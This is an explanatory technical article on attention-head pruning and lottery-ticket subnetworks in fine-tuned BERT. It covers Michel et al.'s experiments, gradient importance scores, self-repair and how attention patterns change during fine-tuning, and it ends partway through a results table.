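# Head pruning and lottery-ticket subnetworks in fine-tuned BERT

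## What pruning can test in a fine-tuned BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns English text into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. A small added layer can then use those vectors to classify the text or find an answer in it. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in missing words in a large body of raw text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples of one task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

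One way to find out what fine-tuning does inside BERT is to prune the model, deleting part of the network and measuring how well the rest performs. Experiments showed that many of BERT's parts can be removed after fine-tuning with little loss of accuracy, and that many small portions of the model can learn a task by themselves. These results have several possible explanations, one of which is that pretraining produces many spare parts and fine-tuning selects from them. Choosing between the explanations depends on what the parts are and what the experimenter did after deleting them.

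### The parts of BERT-base

BERT is a transformer, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Most pruning experiments use BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described. It has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. It splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer takes in these vectors and outputs new ones of the same length.

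A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block mixes information between tokens. It contains 12 attention heads that run in parallel, which makes 144 heads in the whole model. For a token with vector $q$ in a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$, head $h$ computes

$$\mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x},q)=W_o^h\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,W_v^h x_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_q^h q)^\top (W_k^h x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

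The query matrix $W_q$ and the key matrix $W_k$ each reduce the vectors to $d_h = 64$ numbers. Their dot product gives a score for every token in the sequence, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The value matrix $W_v$ transforms each token's vector, and the output matrix $W_o$ maps the weighted sum back to 768 numbers. The query and key matrices therefore determine how much each token contributes, while the value and output matrices determine what it contributes, so a head's output can change even if its attention pattern stays the same.

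The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. The 12 feed-forward blocks hold about 57 million weights, about twice as many as the 144 attention heads. Each head has four 64-by-768 matrices, or about 197,000 weights, for a total of about 28 million. Most of the remaining parameters are in the table of word-piece vectors, which has about 23 million. Removing half of the heads therefore removes only about an eighth of the model's parameters.

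Both blocks have a residual connection, so the layer adds the block's input to its output and then rescales the sum, turning $x$ into $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x+\mathrm{Block}(x))$. When an experimenter deletes a block, its input still reaches the next layer, and the model loses one term in a running sum. The architecture therefore gives the model some tolerance to deletion, regardless of what the model has learned.

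### Pretraining, fine-tuning and GLUE

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words). The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a blank marker, and the model has to predict all the chosen tokens from the words on both sides. This masking of words is unrelated to the weight masks discussed below. The model is also trained to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The parameters at the end of this stage are the pretrained weights, written θ0.

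Fine-tuning BERT for classification adds one small output layer. Every input starts with a special classification token, and the new layer multiplies that token's final vector by a matrix with one row per label to get the label probabilities. For a task with two labels, this matrix has 1,536 weights, which start at random values. Training then updates all the weights, old and new, with three passes over the data for GLUE. The finished model therefore processes a sentence almost entirely with pretrained weights that fine-tuning may have changed.

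Most of the pruning experiments ran on the GLUE benchmark, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled in *GLUE* from nine existing English tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences. The largest, MNLI, has 393,000 training pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest, WNLI, has 634 training examples about what a pronoun refers to. WNLI is flawed because some sentences appear in both the training and the development data with opposite labels, so a model that memorises does worse than one that guesses. Devlin and colleagues left it out of their averages. The tasks between these in size include SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews, 67,000 examples), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical, 8,500) and RTE (entailment again, 2,500).

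### Pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

A pruning experiment applies a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts of the model to keep. The remaining parts form a subnetwork, whose sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero. Structured pruning uses one mask entry for each head or feed-forward block. Magnitude pruning uses one for each weight and removes the weights with the smallest absolute values first.

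In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) applied both structured and magnitude pruning to the same fine-tuned models. For structured pruning, they used gradients to estimate how much the loss depends on each head and feed-forward block, then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one block. For magnitude pruning, they removed 10% of the individual weights at a time, leaving the word-piece embeddings intact. Structured pruning is cruder because it must keep or remove each head whole, but researchers can interpret the result, which is a list of heads, many of them already studied by others. Magnitude pruning leaves some weights in almost every component, so it is much harder to say what the resulting subnetwork consists of.

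The term "lottery ticket" comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), which studied image classifiers rather than BERT. Engineers could delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, but the same sparse network did worse when they trained it from scratch. Frankle and Carbin proposed that the initial weights made the difference. If a dense network with random initial weights $\theta_0$ reaches test accuracy $a$ after $j$ training steps, then according to the hypothesis there is a mask $m$ such that the subnetwork $m\odot\theta_0$ (the initial weights multiplied entry by entry by the mask), trained alone, reaches accuracy $a' \ge a$ in $j' \le j$ steps with far fewer weights. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

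To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin trained the full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again, usually over several rounds. As a control, they kept the same mask (the record of which weights remain) but gave those weights new random initial values. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, winning tickets matched the original accuracy until about 3% of the weights were left, whereas the controls began to fall behind at about 21%, so the mask alone did not explain the success.

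Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, applied the idea to BERT by using the pretrained weights as θ0. A winning ticket is then a subnetwork that starts from θ0, trains alone on the task and matches the full model. Random initial weights contain nothing about any task, so a ticket among them succeeds by chance. Pretrained weights have already been trained at length on text, so a ticket among them might succeed because the surviving weights hold useful language mechanisms, or only because their sizes are convenient for further training. The control is also less clean, because pretrained weights have no known distribution from which to redraw them. Chen and colleagues used two substitutes, ordinary random weights and pretrained weights shuffled within each layer, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement.

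Research on the lottery ticket hypothesis has lost momentum. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) judge the hypothesis well supported but note that it has produced no practical method. They also quote Frankle's own view that people should not be working on it as a research area.

### Three experiments that share the name

Researchers use the word "pruning" for experiments that differ in what happens after the mask is applied. To distinguish them, we write θ1 for the weights after fine-tuning.

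The simplest experiment removes parts of the fine-tuned model and tests it without further training, so the model that runs is $m\odot\theta_1$. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this by multiplying each head's output by a variable and setting that variable to zero for the heads they removed. If accuracy holds up, the trained model did not need those heads for that test set. Michel and colleagues call such a head "redundant given the rest of the model". The rest of the model matters because two heads may do the same work, so that either can be removed but not both. Removing heads one at a time is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing 70 together. The experiment also can't show whether a head's usefulness came from pretraining or fine-tuning, since both shaped $\theta_1$.

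Rewinding and retraining tests whether the surviving weights are enough to learn the task from. The experimenter returns them to their values in θ0 and fine-tunes them with the mask held fixed, starting from $m\odot\theta_0$. Success does not show that the full model relied on these weights, because training can rebuild in one place what the mask removed from another. Prasanna and colleagues report scores both before and after retraining for this reason, since a subnetwork can score poorly before retraining and still learn the task well. A mask taken from a fine-tuned model also contains information about the task, which helps the retrained subnetwork. Comparing the subnetwork with a random mask of the same size is therefore as necessary as comparing it with the full model.

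One can also train only the mask and leave the pretrained weights frozen. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave each weight in BERT's layers a trainable score, kept the weights whose scores passed a threshold and switched off the others. Because a threshold has no useful gradient, they updated each score with the gradient for its on-off value. This kind of mask is called a supermask, a term from *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). Their results were comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, which shows that selecting weights from θ0 without changing their values can be enough to reach a solution.

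The success of mask-only training is weaker evidence than it seems that the pretrained weights already contained the solution, because choosing a mask is itself a powerful form of training. A layer with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million possible masks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) searched for masks over a large image network with random, untrained weights, and found a subnetwork that matched a smaller, fully trained network on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Mask-only training is therefore evidence about pretraining only if it does clearly better on pretrained weights than on random ones.

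### Three accounts of fine-tuning

The reuse account holds that pretraining has already built the mechanisms a task needs, and that fine-tuning selects and adjusts them. Evidence that fine-tuning changes the model little supports this account. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers to recover linguistic facts, such as parts of speech and the types of named entities, from BERT's internal vectors. After fine-tuning on MNLI, accuracy fell by less than one point on seven of the eight tests. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports a correlation above 0.5 between the geometry of the higher layers before and after fine-tuning. But Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models may not use this linguistic information in their predictions, even though they retain it.

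The construction account holds that fine-tuning builds task mechanisms that the pretrained model lacked. Among the tasks that Merchant and colleagues studied, dependency parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence depends on which, fits this account better than MNLI does. Fine-tuning for parsing changed most of the network, from about the fifth layer upwards, even though earlier studies had suggested that pretrained BERT already contained much of the information that parsing requires. The measurement cannot show whether these changes created anything new or only strengthened what was already there.

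On the starting-point account, pretraining helps mainly by placing the weights where training goes well, regardless of what mechanisms they contain. In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) plotted the loss of the larger BERT model around its path through fine-tuning. The loss fell more smoothly and into a wider basin when training started from pretrained weights than when it started from random ones. The account predicts this result, but weights that contain many useful mechanisms might also produce it.

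Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, tested how much of pretraining's benefit remains without the learned mechanisms. They pretrained T5-small, another transformer, on artificial tasks with no language in them, such as copying a string of symbols without its repeats. They then replaced the trained weights with random ones drawn with the same mean and standard deviation for each weight matrix. On average over six tasks, starting from these random weights recovered 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. Since redrawing the weights destroys any learned arrangement, a substantial share of the benefit, at least in that model, came from the scale of the weights, which leaves the other 61% unexplained.

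Both kinds of benefit can occur together. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pretrained image networks on pictures cut into blocks and shuffled. As the blocks got smaller, leaving fewer familiar shapes to recognise, the accuracy advantage over random weights shrank for photographs and clip art, as expected if it came from reuse. The advantage in training speed remained even when the blocks were single pixels.

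The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict about θ0. Suppose a researcher locates the components that carry out a task in the fine-tuned model, then examines the same components in θ0. They should already do recognisably the same work before any task training if fine-tuning reuses them, but not if fine-tuning constructs them. The starting-point account allows either result, but it implies that fine-tuning would work nearly as well from weights with the same overall statistics as θ0 and none of its learned arrangement.

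## Removing attention heads after fine-tuning

The claim that most of BERT's attention heads are redundant goes back to 2019, when Michel and colleagues switched off heads in trained models and tested the remainder without retraining. They used BERT-base, which they fine-tuned on MNLI, and a larger English-to-French translation transformer with 16 heads in each attention layer. They first removed single heads, then all the heads but one within a layer, and finally many heads across the whole model. The first two experiments suggest much more redundancy than the third, and later accounts of the study sometimes mix them up.

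### Removing one head at a time

If $\xi_h$ is the on-off variable by which Michel and colleagues multiplied the output of head $h$, the attention block computes

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(\mathbf{x},q)=\sum_{h=1}^{N_h}\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x},q)$$

For most of BERT's heads, removing just that head changed accuracy on MNLI little, and for some it raised accuracy slightly. These small effects were not pure noise, because the effect of removing a head on one MNLI validation set correlated at above 0.5 with its effect on a second set, which has text from genres absent from the training data.

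The translation model behaved similarly. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human reference translations. Its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. When Michel and colleagues removed these heads one at a time, only 8 of the removals changed the score significantly (p < 0.01), and 4 of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points.

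Newer models also tolerate the loss of most single heads. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four layers of several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and tested them on 500 mathematics problems. Removing a head often did not lower accuracy, but removing one head in the first layer brought it down to nearly zero. They also report gains, including one of 16% in a single category of problems. Some of that gain is probably luck, because it was the best result among many heads on a small part of the test.

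### Leaving one head in a layer

A layer that can lose any one of its 12 heads might still need several of them. Michel and colleagues therefore removed all but the best head from one layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact. BERT's accuracy fell most, by 0.96 points, when they pruned layer 9. It fell by 0.72 points when they pruned layer 8, and for three layers it was slightly higher with one head than with 12. None of the changes was significant at p < 0.01. The result held when they chose the remaining head using 5,000 training examples instead of the validation set.

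A loss in accuracy can be real even if it is not statistically significant. MNLI's validation set has about 9,800 sentence pairs, so at an accuracy near 84%, the standard error of the difference between two independently measured accuracies is about half a point. A true loss of nearly one point could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The losses also do not simply add up across layers. When each of the 12 layers is reduced to one head separately, the changes sum to a modest loss of about 3.3 points. But Michel and colleagues found that they could not reduce either model to one head in every layer at once without retraining it or accepting substantially worse performance. A layer can work with one head partly because the layers around it still have all of theirs.

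In the translation model, the effect of removing heads depended on the type of attention. The decoder, which generates the French sentence, has extra layers that attend to the English sentence. Keeping only one head in the last of these layers lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, whereas the largest drop for any self-attention layer was 1.31. BERT has only self-attention, so models with other kinds of attention may not tolerate head removal as well.

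### The importance score

To remove many heads together, the experimenter has to decide which ones to remove, and 144 heads allow far too many combinations to test. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads with a score based on gradients. Removing head $h$ changes $\xi_h$ from one to zero. If $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, a first-order approximation of the resulting change is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)\big|_{\xi_h=0}-\mathcal{L}(x)\big|_{\xi_h=1}\approx-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}$$

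with the derivative taken at $\xi_h=1$. The size of the derivative therefore estimates how much the loss on that example depends on the head. The importance score is the average size over the data:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

The second expression follows from the chain rule, because $\xi_h$ multiplies the head's output. A head scores high if its output is large and the loss is sensitive to changes in the direction of that output. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all the heads. Michel and colleagues then normalised the scores within each layer.

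The absolute value matters because positive and negative derivatives can cancel when averaged. Suppose a model classifies two film reviews as positive or negative, with a loss of 0.5 on each, meaning it gives the correct label a probability of 61%. For one head, the derivative is +0.4 on the first review and −0.4 on the second. Removing the head lowers the first loss to about 0.1 and raises the second to about 0.9. The probability of the correct label therefore rises to 90% for the first review but falls to 41% for the second, which the model now gets wrong. The plain average of the two derivatives is zero, which would make this head look like the safest one to remove, whereas the average of their absolute values is 0.4.

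The score does not distinguish helpful from harmful influence, so a high value means the head strongly affects the output, whether or not it improves accuracy. The score is also a local estimate. The derivative describes the effect of slightly weakening one head while all the others are present, whereas pruning removes many heads completely.

### Removing heads from the whole model

Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of increasing importance, 10% of the total at a time. On MNLI, they could remove about 40% of BERT's 144 heads (roughly 58) without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they went further. They could remove only about 20% of the translation model's heads. Ranking heads by the damage each one caused when removed alone produced worse pruned models than ranking them by the gradient score.

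BERT tolerated somewhat more pruning on three smaller GLUE tasks. The limit was about 50% of heads on CoLA and on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. On SST-2, the limit was 60%, or about 86 heads.

Most heads are therefore dispensable individually, but on MNLI the study did not remove most of them together. Michel and colleagues concluded that "the majority of heads must remain to avoid catastrophic drops in performance". Later accounts often omit this distinction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a survey by Kadem and Zheng (2026), credits the study with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss, but the study's joint pruning results for BERT range from 40% to 60%. Leaving one head in a layer removes 92% of that layer's heads, but none from other layers.

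### How the answer depends on retraining and on the loss allowed

Recent methods remove 80% of BERT's heads, but under different conditions. In *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) grouped heads with similar attention patterns and kept the most important head from each group, measuring importance with essentially the same gradient score as in 2019. They then fine-tuned the pruned model for three more passes over the data. They compared this with an older method that also ranks heads by gradients but includes no retraining.

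Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, pruned heads from a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of financial text, and did not retrain it. They scored each head by multiplying the sizes of the gradients for its query, key and value matrices. They recalculated the scores after every removal because they found that removing one head changes the gradients of others, including heads in other layers.

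| Study and method | Task | Heads removed | Retraining | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | MNLI | 40% | No | No noticeable loss |
| Livertovsky and colleagues, older gradient method | MNLI | 53% | No | 84.2% to 80.1% |
| Livertovsky and colleagues, older gradient method | MNLI | 81% | No | 84.2% to 63.5% |
| Livertovsky and colleagues, new method | MNLI | 81% | Yes | 84.2% to 81.8% |
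| Guo and Sheridan | Financial sentiment | 81% | No | 96.8% to 90.1% |

On MNLI, 28 heads are nearly enough to preserve accuracy if the model is retrained, but far too few with the older method, which doesn't retrain it. The 18-point gap between the two results overstates the effect of retraining because the methods also kept different heads. The first three rows consistently show that, without retraining, the loss in accuracy on MNLI is noticeable when about half of the heads are removed and very large when 80% are.

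Guo and Sheridan's result depends mostly on how much lost accuracy one accepts. They describe an accuracy of 90.1% as competitive, but the error rate has tripled, from 3.2% to 9.9%. By the standard of "no noticeable loss", their model reached its pruning limit much earlier.

The set of surviving heads can vary, at least after retraining. Livertovsky and colleagues compared their selection with that of a method that learns the mask and weights together, on a five-class version of the film-review task. In a representative run in which each method kept 69 of BERT's 144 heads, the selections had 36 heads in common, compared with about 33 expected by chance. When each method kept only 26 heads, the selections shared 11, compared with about 5 expected by chance. A small group of heads may therefore be hard to replace, while the rest can vary widely with little effect on accuracy.

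### Specialised heads in translation models

Removing heads shows how many a model can spare, but not what the important ones do. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied this in translation models with 48 encoder heads, six layers of eight. They identified three kinds of specialised head from their attention patterns:

- A positional head gives its largest attention weight to the same neighbouring position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time.
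- A syntactic head follows a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object, clearly more often than a simple rule based on position would.
- A rare-word head, of which there was one in the first layer of each model, attends to the least frequent words in the sentence.

In the English–Russian model, the best syntactic head found a verb's object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the positional rule.

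To prune the model, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates:

$$L(\theta,\phi)=L_{\mathrm{xent}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{h}\bigl(1-P(g_h=0\mid\phi_h)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary translation loss. The sum is the expected number of heads whose gate $g_h$ is not zero, and $\phi_h$ contains the parameters of the gate's distribution. A larger $\lambda$ removes more heads. Training pushed nearly every gate fully open or fully closed. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU points. On a simpler dataset of film subtitles, a model with four heads stayed within 0.25 points of the full model.

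Pruning removed the specialised heads last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every function that Voita and colleagues had identified. This suggests that a minority of heads perform identifiable functions and many of the others contribute little. Kadem and Zheng, however, list positional heads among the least important in this study.

Because the encoder kept training while the gates closed, the remaining heads could also learn the functions of the removed ones. As the number of heads fell, Voita and colleagues saw some positional heads begin to track syntax too. They had frozen the decoder to stop functions from moving there. Their 79% therefore reflects how many heads can be removed while the others keep training, so it is comparable to the retrained BERT in the table, not to the 40% that Michel and colleagues removed.

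Pruning a larger model also worked slightly better than training a smaller one from scratch. Voita and colleagues pruned heads throughout the encoder and decoder, then trained new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer. In the smallest configuration, the pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the new one 28.41, compared with 29.6 for the full model. Starting with more heads than necessary appears to help the important ones form, though the advantage is only about half a BLEU point.

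*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified attention model with $H$ heads that must learn $F$ hidden features. With modified softmax functions, which let irrelevant heads reduce their attention, about $H-F$ heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. If real models behaved this way, the number of removable heads would mostly depend on how far the model's size exceeds what the task requires. BERT's features can't be counted so simply, so the formula can't be used to predict how many heads are removable for MNLI.

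### Self-repair

The main objection to reading these results as evidence of redundancy is that removing a head changes the input to later layers, and their output may then change in a way that makes up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It would make the head look unimportant even though the intact model uses it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, demonstrated it in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as an athlete's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output directly adds to the predicted word's score. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output for another prompt and let all later layers respond.

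For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement might also disrupt later layers. After McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted word. Some late feed-forward blocks that lowered the word's score in the intact model also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

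Other researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups to develop. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding self-repair in a model trained without it, though BERT was trained with dropout.

McGrath and colleagues disabled whole layers, a much larger intervention than removing one head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual heads in several families of models and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

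$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where the logit is the score of the correct next word and DE is the head's direct effect on it. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of every model family. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the word better without the head.

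Part of the effect has nothing to do with backup heads. Before it predicts a word, the model divides its running sum of outputs by a number $S$ that grows with the size of the sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

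Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S'=1.02$. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

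They also advise against replacing a head's output with zeros, because this can change the size of the running sum more than other methods. Substituting the head's output on unrelated text keeps the model closer to its normal state. Researchers have also disabled heads by making their attention uniform. Michel and colleagues used zeros throughout, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may explain why removing single heads in those experiments did so little damage.

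In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found a related process in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output. The correction adapted when they changed that output. If they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. If they removed it, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, though they acknowledge that this effect may have a separate cause. They found no such correction in GPT-2, which is closer to BERT in age and design than the other models, so BERT may lack it too.

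All three studies examined next-word prediction instead of classification, and none measured self-repair in BERT. Self-repair is therefore a plausible alternative explanation for BERT that the pruning results do not rule out. It would fit with heads being dispensable individually but not in large numbers, because removing many heads also removes the backups. However, the same pattern would appear if BERT simply had idle heads and pruning had already removed them all.

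A head with an effective backup can receive a low importance score despite contributing to the intact model's output. The score's gradient passes through all the later layers, so it already includes their response to a slightly weaker head. If the backup also has a low score, pruning may remove both heads early. Recalculating the scores after each removal, as Guo and Sheridan did, reduces this risk because the backup's score can rise once the first head is gone.

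Pruning still produces a smaller working model even if the remaining heads suffice only because of self-repair. But self-repair undermines the inference that if a model works without a head, it was not using that head. Describing how a fine-tuned BERT performs its task requires that inference.

### Where the redundancy came from

Michel and colleagues pruned BERT only after fine-tuning and never removed the same heads from the pretrained model, θ0, so they could not tell why 58 heads were removable. Those heads might have been unnecessary even before fine-tuning, or useful for predicting words but not for MNLI. Fine-tuning might also have made the model rely more on the other 86.

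Michel et al. (2019) showed that redundant heads can develop without pretraining. They trained a small German–English translation model from random weights and repeated their pruning test as training progressed. After one or two passes over the data, performance fell steadily with every head they removed, so most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original BLEU score. Fine-tuning BERT on a single task might also make some heads unimportant, although fine-tuning is brief and starts from pretrained weights.

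The pretrained weights alone do not determine how many heads can be removed. Michel and colleagues started from the same θ0 for each task, but they could remove at most 40% of the heads for MNLI and, on the smaller tasks, 50% for CoLA and MRPC and 60% for SST-2. Judging whether a film review is positive may require fewer of the pretrained heads than judging whether one sentence entails another. Fine-tuning may also have changed the heads differently for each task. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the heads before and after fine-tuning.

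## Attention patterns and weights before and after fine-tuning

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks and compared each head's attention maps before and after. For an input of $L$ tokens, a map is an $L$-by-$L$ grid in which each row holds one token's attention weights over the whole input. Only some aspects of attention stayed much the same, though people often cite the study for the claim that fine-tuning changes BERT's attention little.

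### Five attention patterns

Kovaleva and colleagues looked through maps from the pretrained and the fine-tuned models and kept seeing the same five patterns:

- In a vertical pattern, most tokens attend to the same one or two tokens. These are usually the classification token or the separator token that marks the end of each sentence.
- In a diagonal pattern, each token attends to the one before or after it.
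- Some maps combine vertical and diagonal patterns.
- In a block pattern, which occurs in tasks with two sentences, tokens attend to their own sentence.
- A heterogeneous map has no fixed shape and varies with the input.

They expected the heterogeneous maps to be the most likely to capture linguistic structure. To estimate how common these are, they labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a small convolutional network to sort maps into the five classes. The network reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.) It classified 32% of the maps as heterogeneous on MRPC and 61% on QQP, a task about whether two questions on Quora mean the same thing.

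These figures are upper bounds, because a map can be irregular without following any grammatical relation. They are also approximate. Sun and Marasović (2021) reran the analysis in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* and got about 40% for MRPC instead of 32%.

The pattern shares describe only the fine-tuned models. The evidence that the pretrained model has the same patterns comes from inspecting attention maps by eye, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning made any pattern more common. A head could switch from a diagonal to a vertical pattern even if no new type of pattern appeared.

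Kovaleva and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning directs attention to particular kinds of words. Some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects after training on MRPC, RTE and QQP, and some attended more to negation words after training on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. But all these weights were negligible compared with those on the classification and separator tokens.

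### Where attention changes

To measure the change in each head, Kovaleva and colleagues ran the same validation examples through the pretrained and fine-tuned models. They flattened the head's two maps into lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ and computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

On every task except QQP, the last two layers changed most. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, found a similar result for the 24-layer BERT-large. Using a measure of distance between probability distributions, they found that attention changed little in the lower and middle layers and drastically in the last ones. Fine-tuning therefore has little effect on the types of attention pattern or on attention in the lower layers, but it has a larger effect on attention in the top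 layers.

Some of the change in the last layers' attention may have little to do with the task. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models on the same data with different random seeds. On MNLI and SST-2, the two models had nearly the same attention in the lower and middle layers but differed in the last ones. This suggests that the tasks don't require one particular attention pattern in those layers.

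The middle layers can change too, depending on the task. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, fine-tuned BERT-base to mark which words in a sentence a negation applies to. They hypothesised that some heads perform this task through their attention, with each negated word attending most to the negation word, such as "not". They scored every head as a classifier following this rule. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of BERT on a control task of memorising an arbitrary label for each word.

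| Head | Before fine-tuning | After control task | After negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 144 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Layer 8, head 4 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 67.7 |

The scores are F1 on a scale of 100, and marking every word as negated would give 50.7. Before fine-tuning, head 4 in layer 8 scored only slightly higher, but it marked fewer words, and 76% of those were negated. Its attention also depended far more on whether a word was negated than on how far the word was from the negation word.

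This experiment comes close to testing the reuse account against the construction account, because it looks for a task's mechanism in θ0. One head already recognisably tracked negation before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning strengthened it. However, a head's score before fine-tuning hardly predicted how much it would improve (average rank correlation of 0.08), so the gains did not go mainly to heads that already tracked negation. The largest gains were in layers 6 to 10. In BERT-large, the average head improved no more than it did with the control task, so the larger model may handle negation in some other way.

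Fine-tuning can also create attention links between individual words. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) shows an example from a model that judges whether a text answers a question. The word "what" in the question attended to the answer after fine-tuning, but not before. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a broader change of this kind in a newer model that ranks documents for a search query. The model has at least 32 layers, and attention between the query and the document increased throughout layers 8 to 22, so the change was not confined to the top layers.

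### Starting from pretrained or random weights

Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT from weights drawn from a normal distribution. They compared the results with those of the pretrained model before and after fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of their tasks.

| Task | Pretrained, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned from random weights | Fine-tuned from pretrained weights |
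|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 31.7 | 61.0 | 78.6 |
| QNLI | 52.8 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| QQP | 60.9 | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| MRPC | 31.6 | 68.3 | 82.3 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 52.7 | 64.6 |

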